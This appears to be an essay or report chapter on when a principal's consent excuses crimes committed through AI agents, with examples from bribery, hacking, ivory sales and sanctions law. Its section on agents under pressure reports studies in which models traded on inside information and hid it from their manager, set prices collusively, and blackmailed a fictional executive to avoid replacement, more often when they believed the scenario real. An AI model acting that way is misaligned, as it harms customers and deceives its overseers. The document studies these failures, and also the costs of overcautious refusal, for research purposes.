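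That last point counts against the idea that the rule protects public order. If it did, the two youths could have fought lawfully in a locked garage. Slater describes the public peace as a negative good, meaning protection from interference, and two people who agree to fight in private interfere with nobody else. English law also has a separate offence of affray for violence that would make a bystander fear for their safety.

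Protecting the fighters does not explain the whole rule either, because boxing is lawful and a professional bout can do far more damage than a bloody nose. Ayesha (2026) argues from such exceptions that the courts judge what the consent is for. In *R v Wilson* (1996), the Court of Appeal accepted a wife's consent when her husband branded his initials on her body at her request, although the House of Lords had rejected consent in *R v Brown* three years earlier. Ayesha also points to *R v Meachen* (2006), under which consent to physical contact can prevent liability if nobody intended or foresaw an injury. If two friends wrestle on a lawn and one unexpectedly breaks a wrist, neither is therefore guilty of assault.

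Lord Lane's ruling is best understood as protecting the fighters, unless the activity has enough social value to justify the risk. The ruling could also be defended by the danger that a fight leads to a feud, or by hospital costs, though rugby injuries also put people in hospital. Lord Lane treats the public interest as a reason to limit consent, but the interest harmed is still the younger boy's own. The four-step argument therefore explains the disorder in *Coney* much better than it explains the locked garage. An AI agent has to respect the limit in either case. It may book a hall for a properly supervised boxing match, but it should refuse to arrange a bare-knuckle fight between two angry customers, even if both have signed the same waiver.

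### Paying an employee and paying an official

The effect of consent on bribery depends largely on whom the recipient works for. Suppose a hotel in Buffalo, New York, needs 5,000 towels, and a supplier offers the purchasing manager $1,000 to buy from him. Under section 180.00 of New York's Penal Law, commercial bribery means giving an employee a benefit "without the consent" of the employer, with intent to influence how the employee conducts the employer's business. If the hotel's owner knows about the $1,000 and agrees to it, perhaps because he treats it as part of the manager's pay, this offence has not taken place. His agreement has to cover the real payment, so he has not consented to $1,000 if the manager tells him only that she is getting "a small thank-you".

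Suppose the hotel offers a city inspector $1,000 to pass its kitchen, and the head of her department approves. New York's offence of bribing a public servant makes no exception for an employer's consent. The head of department also holds his office on the public's behalf, so he has no more right than the inspector does to sell her judgement. He risks becoming an accomplice by approving the payment.

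In Germany, even the towel deal may be a crime. Since 2015, section 299 of the Criminal Code has contained two forms of private bribery. In the first, an employee takes a payment for breaching her duties to the firm, which is an offence only if she acts "without the consent" of the firm. In the second, she takes a payment for unfairly preferring one competitor over another. The second form does not mention the firm's consent, and most German writers consider such consent irrelevant because the provision protects fair competition. If the same supplier paid €1,000 to a purchasing manager in Munich, the hotel's owner could consent to her breach of duty but could not consent on behalf of a rival who offered better towels at a lower price.

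Some benefits to officials can be lawful, but only with formal permission. Under section 331 of the German code, the competent authority may approve a benefit that the official did not ask for, such as a box of chocolates from a grateful applicant. Section 332, which covers payments for breaching an official duty, allows no such approval. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a payment meant to influence a foreign official in order to win business is an offence unless the written law that applies to the official permits or requires them to be influenced by it. An AI agent negotiating a contract abroad therefore cannot rely on a minister's spoken assurance that everyone makes such payments.

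### What the owner of a computer can authorise

Laws against hacking leave it almost entirely to a system's owner to decide whether access is authorised. Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is an offence only if it is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is authorised if someone entitled to control it has consented. A bakery can therefore pay a security firm, or instruct an AI agent, to break into the bakery's own ordering system and look for weaknesses, which would be a crime without the bakery's consent.

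It can be hard to establish who is entitled to consent. In September 2019 police in Adel, Iowa, arrested two security testers they found in the county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired the testers' firm, Coalfire, to try to get in, but the county owned the building, and the sheriff denied that the state could authorise a break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020. An AI agent that tests a computer system could face the same problem, since the customer who orders the test may only rent the server.

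The owner's authorisation also covers only the owner's system. Suppose the agent finds a password in the bakery's files that opens its flour supplier's accounts. The bakery may have been entitled to keep the password for placing orders, but it cannot authorise the agent to look through the supplier's records. Or suppose the bakery wants to know how much traffic its website can take, and the site shares a server with 30 other shops. If the agent floods the site and the server fails, all 31 shops go offline. The hosting company, not the bakery, can authorise such a test of the server, and the Computer Misuse Act has a separate offence of unauthorised acts that impair a computer, which can be committed recklessly.

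Some statutes let the owner's consent rule out a criminal offence but not necessarily a civil claim. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a company that controls a private network does not commit the offence of unlawful interception by intercepting messages on it, but the people whose messages it reads may still be able to sue.

An AI agent should therefore assess each offence separately, as the German court did with the race. For every offence a task might involve, it has to ask what the provision protects, whose consent counts, and whether that person has agreed to this particular act. If consent removes one offence, the agent must still check the others. Consent that fails for one charge can still count for another, as with the willing heroin user in Kiel. In the bakery's case, the agent can start testing the ordering system on the owner's instructions, but should leave the supplier's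 accounts alone and write to the hosting company before sending any traffic.

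## How an AI agent can recognise an offence that consent does not excuse

An agent with an unfamiliar task, like the one testing the bakery's systems, has to find out who can permit each part of it. The statutes and cases suggest an order for its questions:

1. Describe the act apart from the instruction.
2. List the offences it may fall under in each jurisdiction involved.
3. Check whether the text of each offence requires that somebody did not consent, or that the person acting had no licence.
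4. Identify the holder of the protected interest.
5. Ask whether the person consenting is the only holder.
6. If not, look for a valid licence and verify it.
7. Act, ask a question, refuse or offer a lawful alternative.

This procedure was reconstructed from the legal materials and is not an established standard. A principal gains no legal protection when an agent follows it, and a lawyer might reasonably arrange the steps differently.

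### Selling a piano with ivory keys

Suppose a woman in Leeds tells her AI agent, "Sell my grandmother's piano. It's mine and I'm happy for it to go." The piano dates from 1910 and has ivory keys. A pianist in Bristol offers £900.

If the agent sets aside the principal's ownership and willingness, it is left with the act of arranging the sale of an object that contains elephant ivory. The description must also include any means the agent chooses itself. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that principals rarely specify everything. If someone wants a document sent overnight but doesn't name a courier, agency law lets the agent make a reasonable choice. But they also write that "The principal's authority never supersedes the law", so an agent cannot treat an illegal shortcut as part of what its principal left unsaid.

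A description can also be too narrow. If one AI agent sells an investor's shares and another buys them for a second account she owns, each agent sees only an ordinary order. Recognising the wash trade requires looking at both orders. An agent that divides a task among other agents should describe the whole task before dividing it.

The buyer and seller of the piano are both in England, so the main statute is the UK's Ivory Act 2018. If the buyer lived in Boston, the agent would also have to check export permit rules and American import law. Which country's law applies may depend on the principal's nationality or on where shares trade, so the location of the agent's servers is a poor guide. O'Keefe and colleagues expect capable agents to find the applicable laws, track changes to them and consult human lawyers in hard cases.

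The wording of an offence often shows whose permission matters. "Without the consent of the owner" means a private person can give it, while "without a permit" means it must come from an authority. The Ivory Act prohibits dealing in ivory unless an exemption applies, even if the owner agrees to the deal. One exemption covers musical instruments made before 1975 that are less than 20% ivory by volume, if the owner has registered them. Dealing includes arranging a sale, so an agent's emails to a pianist to arrange one would count.

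The agent should read the text of the law before it considers the law's purpose, because a legislature or court can let a private person's permission defeat a charge even if the law also serves the public. In American insider-trading law, for example, permission from the source of the information can defeat a charge. If the text does not settle the question, stated purposes, named victims and court decisions are better evidence of whose interest the law protects than chapter headings are.

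The Ivory Act is meant to protect elephants by shrinking the market for ivory. This is a public interest, and the Act does not name any injured person. The woman is the piano's only owner, but she shares that interest with the rest of the public, so she cannot waive it, even with the pianist's agreement.

She therefore needs the registration, which costs £20 online. The agent should check who issued a licence, who may use it, which act it covers and when it ends. A registration under the Ivory Act covers only the present owner, so the pianist would need a new one to sell the piano on. Where possible, the agent should consult the authority's own records rather than a document attached to an email. The Environment Agency's public register lets anyone check whether an English haulier is registered to carry waste, but the agent still has to notice that this registration does not allow the haulier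 to bury it.

In this case the agent should offer to help register the piano and then advertise it. If it refused as soon as it read the word "ivory", the woman would lose a £900 sale for no good reason. If it sold the piano without registering it first, it would break the law, even though buyer and seller both agree to the sale and the elephant died more than a century ago.

Before refusing, the agent can ask a question if the answer might make the act lawful, such as "When was the piano made?" Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't help, because being sure does not give the principal a licence. If no answer could make the act lawful, the agent should refuse without hinting at a story it would accept.

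Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that an agent that follows only the letter of the law may find a technically legal way to defeat its purpose, but that following the purpose requires moral and social judgement, which brings back the disagreements about values that law-following AI was supposed to avoid. This objection is strong against an agent that uses a law's purpose to decide how far a prohibition extends. Here the agent uses the purpose only to decide whose consent could count, after the text has shown that a prohibition may apply.

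The German dispute about the drunk driver's passenger shows that even that narrower question can be hard. In such a case, the agent should normally follow the courts' reading and tell its principal that scholars disagree.

### When society is the victim

The US Sentencing Guidelines contain one of the few official instructions for identifying the victim of an offence that injures nobody in particular. A federal judge sentencing someone for several crimes must decide whether to treat them as one harm or several. Under section 3D1.2, the judge groups counts (individual charges) that involve the same victim and the same act or plan.

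This rule would be hard to apply to a drug sale without some idea of who the victim is. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 417* therefore explained in the official commentary that for offences with no identifiable victims, such as drug or immigration offences, "society at large is the victim". The judge treats the harmed societal interest as the victim when grouping counts.

In the commentary's examples, the judge groups the counts when a person enters the country unlawfully and possesses false evidence of citizenship, because both offences harm closely related interests protected by immigration laws. The judge does not group the counts when a person sells drugs and breaks an immigration law, because those offences harm different interests.

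Courts have used the same reasoning to distinguish private victims from public ones. In a judgment published by FindLaw, a federal appeals court explained that the victims of fraud are the people who lost money or property, while the victim of money laundering is "ordinarily society at large". Suppose a swindler takes $50,000 from a retired couple and passes it through a friend's car wash to hide where it came from. The couple are the victims of the fraud, while the friend, who agreed to the laundering, is an accomplice to it rather than a victim.

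OpenJurist's *United States v. Bruder* shows a judge using a law's purpose to identify the interest it protects. Bruder's two offences were possessing a gun despite a criminal conviction and possessing an unregistered one. The district court reasoned that Congress had passed the first law to keep guns from people likely to misuse them, and the second to regulate lethal weapons through registration, so it found two distinct harms to society. An AI agent can reason in the same way, and the example shows why it should not stop at a phrase as broad as "public safety". A court order restoring a man's right to own guns would satisfy the first law but would not register his weapon.

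The commentary concerns sentencing, not consent, so it is only a clue. It also focuses on the one person whom the offence "directly and most seriously" affects. For a mixed offence, an agent using this test could identify the individual victim and overlook the harm to the public interest.

The clue is also due to be removed from the current rules. The Federal Register (2025) published a proposal to replace the five guidelines on multiple counts, including section 3D1.2, with a single new section 3D1.1. The U.S. Sentencing Commission adopted a version in April 2026. According to its *2026 Multiple Counts Amendment* (2026), the change takes effect on 1 November 2026 unless Congress stops it.

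The U.S. Sentencing Commission changed the rule for simplicity, not because it took a new view of who the victims are. Its *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) estimates that 93% of nearly 11,000 multiple-count cases from fiscal year 2024 would have had the same sentence under the new rule.

The replacement contains two lists that an agent could easily misuse. The first covers offences that judges measure by total harm or quantity, including drug trafficking, firearms and tax offences. The second covers mainly physical harm to individual victims. The lists do not separate offences against the public from offences against individuals. The first includes theft and fraud, which usually have identifiable victims, and the second includes perjury and obstruction of justice. An agent that treated the first as a list of offences against the public would wrongly conclude that a car owner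 cannot consent to a friend taking her car.

### Five requests

The procedure is quick for most requests. An agent asked to delete its principal's holiday photographs can stop checking once it establishes that they are hers and that nobody else has a claim to them. The last column of the table gives a fact that would change the agent's answer.

| Request | Whose interest is at stake? | Who could permit it? | What should the agent do? | What would change the answer? |
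|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete my old files" | The principal's | The principal | Delete them | An investigator has demanded the files |
| "Sell my shares from account A to account B, at a higher price each time" | Everyone who relies on the market price | No private person | Refuse the trades | She only wants the shares in account B, which a transfer would achieve |
| "Pay this supplier", whom OFAC has sanctioned | The public's, through US foreign policy | OFAC | Hold the payment and look for a licence | A licence covers this payment |
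| "Bury these drums of solvent in my field" | Everyone who uses the groundwater | The environmental regulator | Refuse, and find a licensed disposal firm | The site has a permit for this waste |
| "Reduce my tax bill by using this year's savings allowance" | The treasury's, but only in tax that is due | The principal may choose, because Parliament created the allowance | Open the account | The plan needs a false tax return |

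The request to delete files shows that owning something does not always make it lawful to destroy it. Under US federal law, a person who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the record is their own. The principal's consent can waive her own interest in keeping the files, but not the public's interest in the investigation. An agent that finds a subpoena in the same folder should stop and tell her.

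In the supplier's case, the agent holds the payment because it may be lawful, and an answer from OFAC or a close reading of a general licence could settle whether it is. If the principal wants the wash trades to show outsiders a false price, no further information from her would make them lawful, but the agent can still ask what she is trying to achieve.

### When refusal is the mistake

An agent that refuses too much can do real damage. Suppose an import company's agent handles 10,000 payments a month, of which ten would go to sanctioned suppliers. Its name-matching tool flags all ten, but it also flags 2% of the other 9,990 because a name resembles one on the sanctions list. About 200 of the roughly 210 flagged payments are therefore innocent.

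If the agent refused every flagged payment, it would be wrong about 95% of the time, but refusing none would be worse, given the penalties. It should hold each payment briefly and compare dates of birth, addresses and company numbers, which will probably clear most of the innocent suppliers.

Some groups may bear most of these mistakes. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in the workshop report that an agent could learn to use a substitute for a protected characteristic when deciding what to refuse. For example, an agent that has learned that men commit more violent crimes might refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman. An agent that treated every customer with an Iranian surname as a sanctions risk would make the same mistake. The surname does not show where the customer lives, whom he works for or whether OFAC has listed him, and the agent can usually check those facts directly.

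A request can also involve serious harm and still be lawful. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, includes the example of a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to help without moralising. Tobacco kills far more people than exporting goods without a licence does, but a legislature has chosen to regulate its sale rather than ban it. An agent that substituted its own view of public health for that decision would no longer be following the law.

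An agent is more likely to make the opposite mistake when an offence does no visible harm. According to Riedl and Desai, AI companies have largely settled on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which makes models resist requests such as calling in a bomb threat. Neither a wash trade nor a payment for 40 good pumps puts anyone in obvious danger, so an agent trained mainly to notice people in danger might carry out both.

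### What developers have written down

The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and neither the businesses that build on OpenAI's models nor their users can override them. OpenAI describes these rules as mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour that could "violate laws". A user's consent therefore cannot override that prohibition. But the model still has to work out whether an act would be illegal, which may itself depend on consent.

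OpenAI has narrowed its rule on illegal activity. Under the first version, the assistant "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". The blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes this rule and questions whether American law goes that far. By February 2025 the rule had the heading "Comply with applicable laws", as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, and forbade the assistant only to "engage" in illegal activity. The change matters less for an AI agent that acts than for a chatbot, because explaining how a crime works is often legal, while helping someone commit one can itself be an offence. The Texan pump seller's agent would engage in illegal activity by forwarding the email to Istanbul.

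Refusing to commit an offence is different from policing one. OpenAI prohibits its models from pursuing the goal of acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing as an example. The company itself monitors for misuse and, after human review, may refer cases to law enforcement if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. So an agent that finds solvent drums on a farm should decline to book their burial, but should not telephone the regulator on its own initiative. A broker that has to report suspicious orders can instruct its agent to pass them to a compliance officer, who then makes the report.

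Several other rules in the *Model Spec* fit the last two steps of the procedure. The output of a tool, such as a web page the model has opened, has no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives it some. In one example, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, and the model asks before following one to switch off two-factor authentication. Likewise, if a supplier's email reads "We are licensed, please proceed", an agent should treat it as evidence about a licence and still check the claim.

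OpenAI also wants models to ask before actions with serious consequences if the user may have made a mistake or it is unclear where an instruction came from. But it warns that too many trivial confirmations could lead users to approve everything automatically. That is another reason to ask how old the piano is rather than whether the woman is sure. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

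Anthropic takes a less rule-bound approach in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Before Claude helps with something risky, Anthropic asks it to weigh factors including how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it. If a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should generally favour that person's autonomy. The constitution also lists the rule of law among the values at stake.

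The words "only" and "legal" exclude many of the same cases as the four-step argument. A climber who wants a route up a dangerous but permitted rock face is risking only her own life. The farmer with the solvent would be breaking the law and putting other people at risk.

Weighing harms is less reliable for offences that matter only when many people or firms commit them. An agent that judged each request separately by its consequences might approve the discharges of all 1,000 firms on the river, so it should ask about the legal limit before it weighs the harm.

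### What models know about the law

These rules help little if the model cannot tell what the law is, but models have rapidly become better at this. O'Keefe and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a widely used set of 162 legal reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and by spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 was earning several A+ grades.

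The A+ grades came from University of Maryland professors, who marked o3's answers to eight final exams. Its weakest grade was a B in administrative law, where it missed a 2024 Supreme Court decision that overturned a central doctrine of the subject shortly after the model's training data ended. An agent that missed a change in the law in the same way could commit an offence.

Exams are also easier than real tasks in that the people taking them know there is a legal problem. A homeowner who tells her agent to find the cheapest builder has not mentioned tax, and the agent may see no sign of a cash deal until the ninth of 12 messages.

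O'Keefe and colleagues add that many legal tests apply to a single jurisdiction, and that test questions can leak into the data companies use to train later models. A model that scores well on American questions may not know whether a Swiss court would accept a landowner's consent. They also describe research in which models, like human jurors, judged reasonable care more by how common a precaution was than by its cost and effectiveness. If that tendency carries over to tax, a model might judge a cash job without VAT more leniently because so many builders offer one.

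The same workshop report discusses argument graphs, which set out each legal argument and how it connects to the conclusion. Researchers have drawn them for US trade secret law and for the ownership of wild animals. An agent could record the seven steps in such a graph. A human reviewer would then see, for instance, that the agent had correctly treated clean water as a public interest but had accepted a permit that had expired in March.

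### What models do under pressure

An AI agent can identify an act as illegal and still do it. The best-known early demonstration was a 2023 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 managed trades at a fictional investment firm. The firm was doing badly and its managers wanted better results, but they had made it clear that trading on inside information was unacceptable. When a colleague passed on a secret tip about a merger, GPT-4 used it in roughly three-quarters of the runs, and it usually hid the real reason for the trade from its manager afterwards. Instructions that strongly discouraged illegal conduct made this much less common but did not eliminate it.

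GPT-4 is now obsolete, so the experiment is useful mainly for its design. Nobody in it had permission to trade. A harder test would have the source of the tip agree to the trade, because that agreement might defeat the American charge but not the European one.

In late 2025, Li, Fung and colleagues published a broader test, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave 12 models 40 tasks in which a legal, ethical or safety constraint conflicted with a performance target. Each task had one version that ordered the model to get the result and another that only put it under pressure to do so. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and nine of the 12 models fell between 30% and 50%. Models often recognised their own actions as unethical when the researchers asked them separately, so for those models a better procedure for recognising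 offences would not have been enough.

Pricing experiments come closer to an offence that consists of agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices and sales but could not talk to each other, and nobody told them to collude. They still settled on prices above the competitive level, which benefited the firms at the expense of their simulated customers. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected the prices. When the researchers reminded the agents that undercutting a rival would sell more units, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level.

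Human managers who watch their rivals but set prices independently would probably commit no crime under the Sherman Act, because they would have made no agreement. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported behaviour that was much easier to classify. It had several AI agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year, giving them email and telling them to do whatever it took to maximise their final bank balance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and celebrated when they raised their prices.

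For humans, this would be textbook price-fixing, and every seller in the market had consented to it. An agent that checked only whether the other parties agreed would have found four willing participants. The customers had a reason to object, but they had no part in the emails. The result shows that a model can propose an illegal agreement without anyone suggesting one, though it comes from a game with no real customers, the instructions almost invited misconduct, and the model showed signs of knowing that it was in a simulation.

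Every test of this kind is less reliable if the model can tell that it is being watched. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during evaluation and stops once oversight weakens. Anthropic's 2025 research on agentic misalignment offers some experimental support for this concern. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. The comparison is only suggestive, because what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate. Blackmail also has an obvious victim, and a model might behave differently when the offence is acting without a permit.

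### Changing only the consent

None of these behavioural experiments kept the offence the same and changed only who had agreed to it. Researchers could easily build such a test by giving an agent two tasks, deleting a competitor's archive and burying solvent in the principal's own field, and running each in four versions.

| What the agent finds | Delete a competitor's archive | Bury solvent in the principal's field |
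|---|---|---|
| Nobody has given permission | Refuse | Refuse |
| The principal writes "I agree to this" | Refuse | Refuse |
| The competitor, or every neighbour, agrees in writing | Delete it | Refuse |
| The environmental regulator has issued a valid permit | Refuse | Bury it |

An agent that refused everything would get six of the eight cases right, or 75%, but would block both lawful tasks. An agent that treated any sign of permission as sufficient would complete both lawful tasks but get only four cases right. A single accuracy score would therefore rank the first agent higher, even though it is useless. Researchers should report wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance separately, and include as many lawful requests as unlawful ones.

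Researchers could then make the cases harder by giving the permit an earlier expiry date, moving the field to another country or having the principal insist that the regulator would agree. Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark of legal compliance, modelled on an existing test of truthfulness, that would also look for agents whose behaviour changes with the context. Pairs of requests that differ only in who consented would suit this benchmark. Researchers would need to run the pairs with and without obvious monitoring, and keep watching the agent after release, because a model may recognise the archive and solvent cases once they have appeared in a published test.

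## How strictly an AI agent should follow laws that no victim invokes

Even if an AI agent correctly works out that burying solvent in its principal's field is a crime, its developer still has to decide how it should respond. The developer could design it to refuse every offence, to refuse only serious ones, or to go ahead when the law is unclear. This choice matters most for offences that injure nobody in particular, because often no one else can stop them.

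### Crimes that nobody reports

A shopkeeper who finds her till empty calls the police. But when a builder and his customer agree on a cash price without VAT, neither has a reason to report it, and the treasury doesn't know the job took place. Wash trades, cartels and willing drug sales are similar. Investigators have to look for these crimes through audits, inspections, test purchases and informants, and they miss many.

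Tax figures suggest how much this matters. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people misreport about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income subject to little or no third-party reporting. Some of the difference is honest error, since self-employed people have harder calculations to do.

An AI henchman, which obeys the law only when that is advantageous, would break laws when it was unlikely to be caught. Suppose lawful disposal of a load of solvent costs £3,000, burying it costs £500 and the fine for burying it is £50,000. If a neighbour is likely to notice and complain, so that the chance of a fine is 50%, burial has an expected cost of £25,500 and the henchman pays for lawful disposal. If only a chance inspection would reveal the solvent, and the risk of a fine is 2%, the expected cost of burial is £1,500 and the henchman buries it.

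Some current models respond to weak enforcement in a similar way. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, told purchasing agents that the law required environmentally certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied with the law every time when the prompt didn't mention a fine or audit, but only 34% of the time when it mentioned a small fine and an unlikely audit. Five of the 12 models complied every time with both prompts.

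O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI henchmen to leave less evidence than human accomplices. A henchman would not betray its principal for a lighter sentence, its memory might be erasable, and it might hide its crimes even from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. Losing human insiders is a particular problem where no victim complains. The US markets regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in larger cases, and competition authorities often let off the first cartel member to confess. A firm that replaces five traders with an AI agent has five fewer employees who might report a crime.

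But an AI agent can leave better evidence than a human. If its provider keeps records, investigators with a warrant can read what it did. In 96% of the more than 6,000 violations that Okamoto and colleagues recorded, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking. Whether AI agents make these crimes harder to find therefore depends partly on who keeps the records and for how long.

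A law-following AI would refuse to bury the drums however small the risk of discovery. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if the state could rely on this, it would need fewer investigators and would have less cause to search or watch its citizens. They make this claim about public law in general. Their two detailed stories about AI henchmen concern the extortion of a teenager and the assassination of a presidential candidate, both of which have an obvious victim. The argument for offences without a complainant therefore combines their claims with others:

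| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AI henchmen would make crime cheaper and harder to trace | O'Keefe and colleagues |
| Agents that refuse unlawful orders reduce the need for policing | O'Keefe and colleagues |
| Without a complainant, detection depends mostly on investigators | How tax, drug and market offences usually come to light |
| Refusal by design is especially valuable for these offences | An inference from the other claims |

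This inference goes further than O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's proposal in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025). They insist only that agents exercising the government's most coercive powers, such as surveillance and prosecution, must follow the law. They do not necessarily want to stop private actors from using AI henchmen, because law enforcement and civil suits can probably restrain such use significantly. That is plausible for a swindler whose victims can sue him, but much less so for the builder paid in cash, whose only customer agreed to the deal. Private agents that handle tax, securities or waste are therefore good candidates for a stricter rule.

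If the agent refuses, the farmer can still arrange the crime by telephoning a haulier herself. But a company that wanted to bury a thousand loads would need people to arrange them, and any of those people might reveal the crime.

### When a loosely enforced law becomes strict

At the 2025 Cambridge workshop on law-following AI, participants compared automatic compliance to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they approve of, such as traffic rules. For example, according to the workshop report, if automated monitoring replaced today's selective enforcement of the EU's data protection regulation, rules that are now rarely enforced would be enforced routinely, even where legislators never meant them to apply so aggressively.

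Adultery was a crime in New York from 1907 until November 2024, although prosecutors had charged only about a dozen people since 1972. Neither the lovers' consent nor a spouse's tolerance was a defence. An agent that refused to help with any offence would have declined to book a hotel weekend for a man and his new partner if he had left his wife years earlier but never divorced her, and few New Yorkers can have wanted the law to work like that.

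Refusal is still much milder than enforcement. *Superintelligence and Law* describes perfect enforcement as AI agents discovering and penalising even the most minor infractions, for instance by watching traffic cameras and issuing fines. After a refusal, the man in New York would have had no fine or criminal record, and he could have rung the hotel. The difference would shrink if hotels took bookings only through AI agents, because a refusal by every agent would amount to a ban.

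One can also argue that strict application exposes bad laws. President Ulysses S. Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. If AI agents had refused thousands of hotel bookings because of New York's adultery law, the state might have repealed it sooner.

But sometimes people have to break a law to get rid of it. Connecticut had banned the use of contraceptives since 1879. In 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to decide a challenge to the ban, largely because the state almost never enforced it. Estelle Griswold and Lee Buxton then opened a birth control clinic in New Haven, the police arrested them, and a court fined them $100 each. The Supreme Court decided their case in 1965 and struck down the ban.

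An agent designed never to assist an offence could not have booked patients for Griswold's clinic, but she could have kept the appointment book by hand, so its refusal would only have inconvenienced her. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Perfect enforcement could do more damage than a strict agent because, as *Superintelligence and Law* warns, the state might punish people who challenge a law before they can effectively put their case to a court.

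### Too many crimes

The adultery law was one small example of a wider problem. Douglas Husak, the philosopher who would limit possession offences, argues in *Overcriminalization* that American criminal law punishes far too much. There are so many overlapping offences that police and prosecutors in practice decide whom to punish. Husak would allow an offence only if, among other things, it targets wrongful conduct and a nontrivial harm or evil. If he is right, an agent that obeyed every criminal statute would be obeying many that should not exist.

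Husak is mainly concerned with punishment, which deliberately deprives people of something and condemns them. An agent that declines to place an order does neither, so a weaker reason can justify its refusal. But refusals still have drawbacks, and few people would want an agent to follow every forgotten by-law as strictly as the law against murder.

O'Keefe and colleagues think it matters much more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking, and that requiring it to obey every law may be too burdensome. But if an agent must obey only some laws, somebody has to choose which ones. If the developer chooses, the discretion that Husak worries about passes from prosecutors to a private company, which voters cannot remove. A legislature could avoid this by publishing the list itself.

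A list of only crimes with obvious victims, like those in the Californian and New York statutes on frontier AI, would leave out tax evasion, market manipulation and pollution. A better test is what would happen if everybody's agents did the same thing. A million small discharges could ruin a river, while a million hotel bookings for unfaithful spouses would have little effect on the public. *Superintelligence and Law* raises a similar concern about very large numbers of agents making rapid decisions that are individually harmless but destructive together.

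### Enacted law and a developer's own values

If an agent's limits do not come from the law, they will mostly come from the company that built it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the early 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which refused to generate pictures of a "white couple" but generated pictures of couples of other races. They expect such disputes whenever a company builds one group's values into a product that everyone uses. They argue that in a republic, enacted law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. It also has recognised texts, and courts to settle disputes about what they mean.

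Kolt and colleagues treat compliance with the law as a minimum, to which developers can add other standards. They also say that companies often choose their models' principles without enough public input or scrutiny.

This argument is especially strong for public interests. Under almost any developer's values, an agent should not help a kidnapper. But ordinary morality does not settle whether a factory may discharge 0.6 units of waste a day or 0.8, or when a licence to import diesel should expire. Somebody has to set one limit for everyone, and an elected legislature, or an authority answerable to it, has a better claim to do so than a software company.

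Hernandez Delgado only partly accepts the claim about democratic legitimacy. Laws can lag behind social change and reflect the biases of dominant groups, and an agent that works across borders may face conflicting laws. These are good reasons not to treat the law as a complete guide to conduct, but they do not show that a developer's values would be more representative.

### Crimes against a repressive state

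East Germany made it a crime to leave the country without permission. Suppose a woman there in 1985 could have asked an AI agent to plan her route to the West, and a friend had agreed to drive her. Nobody would have been hurt, but the state would have claimed the protected interest as its own, so her consent could not have excused the offence under East German law. The four-step argument identifies who can lift a prohibition, but it doesn't show that anyone should obey it.

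O'Keefe and colleagues warn that in an autocracy, agents that rigorously follow the law could prevent acts of resistance or become a tool for compulsory surveillance, so that law-following AI would promote "rule by law" instead of the rule of law. They leave the problem for future research, but their argument bases the legitimacy of law on democratic institutions, so it does not support obeying a dictator's decrees.

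One possible answer is to let higher law override ordinary statutes. Kolt and colleagues list constitutional and international law among the laws an agent could follow. East Germany had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects everyone's freedom to leave any country. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice relied partly on that treaty when it held that East German law did not justify two border guards in shooting a man dead at the Berlin Wall in 1984, and it upheld their convictions.

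The judges decided that case after East Germany had ceased to exist. A developer with staff in a repressive country could not so easily tell its agents to ignore the local law, and might have to choose between leaving the country and withdrawing some services. The exception would have to be narrow and cover only clear violations of basic rights. Otherwise, the builder who deals in cash would claim that VAT violates his basic rights. Even with such a narrow exception, an agent would be safer than one that obeyed any government without limit.

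### Doubt about the law and doubt about being caught

Even a sensible list of laws will leave borderline cases. O'Keefe and colleagues would sometimes let an agent take an action it thinks may be illegal. The workshop report likewise suggests that there are many laws agents should probably not follow "perfectly".

This tolerance should cover doubt about what the law is, not doubt about whether anyone will find out. A careful broker might reasonably place a new kind of share order if there is a 10% chance that a court would hold it unlawful. But a broker who places a plainly unlawful order because the regulator has only a 10% chance of noticing is knowingly helping a client break the law.

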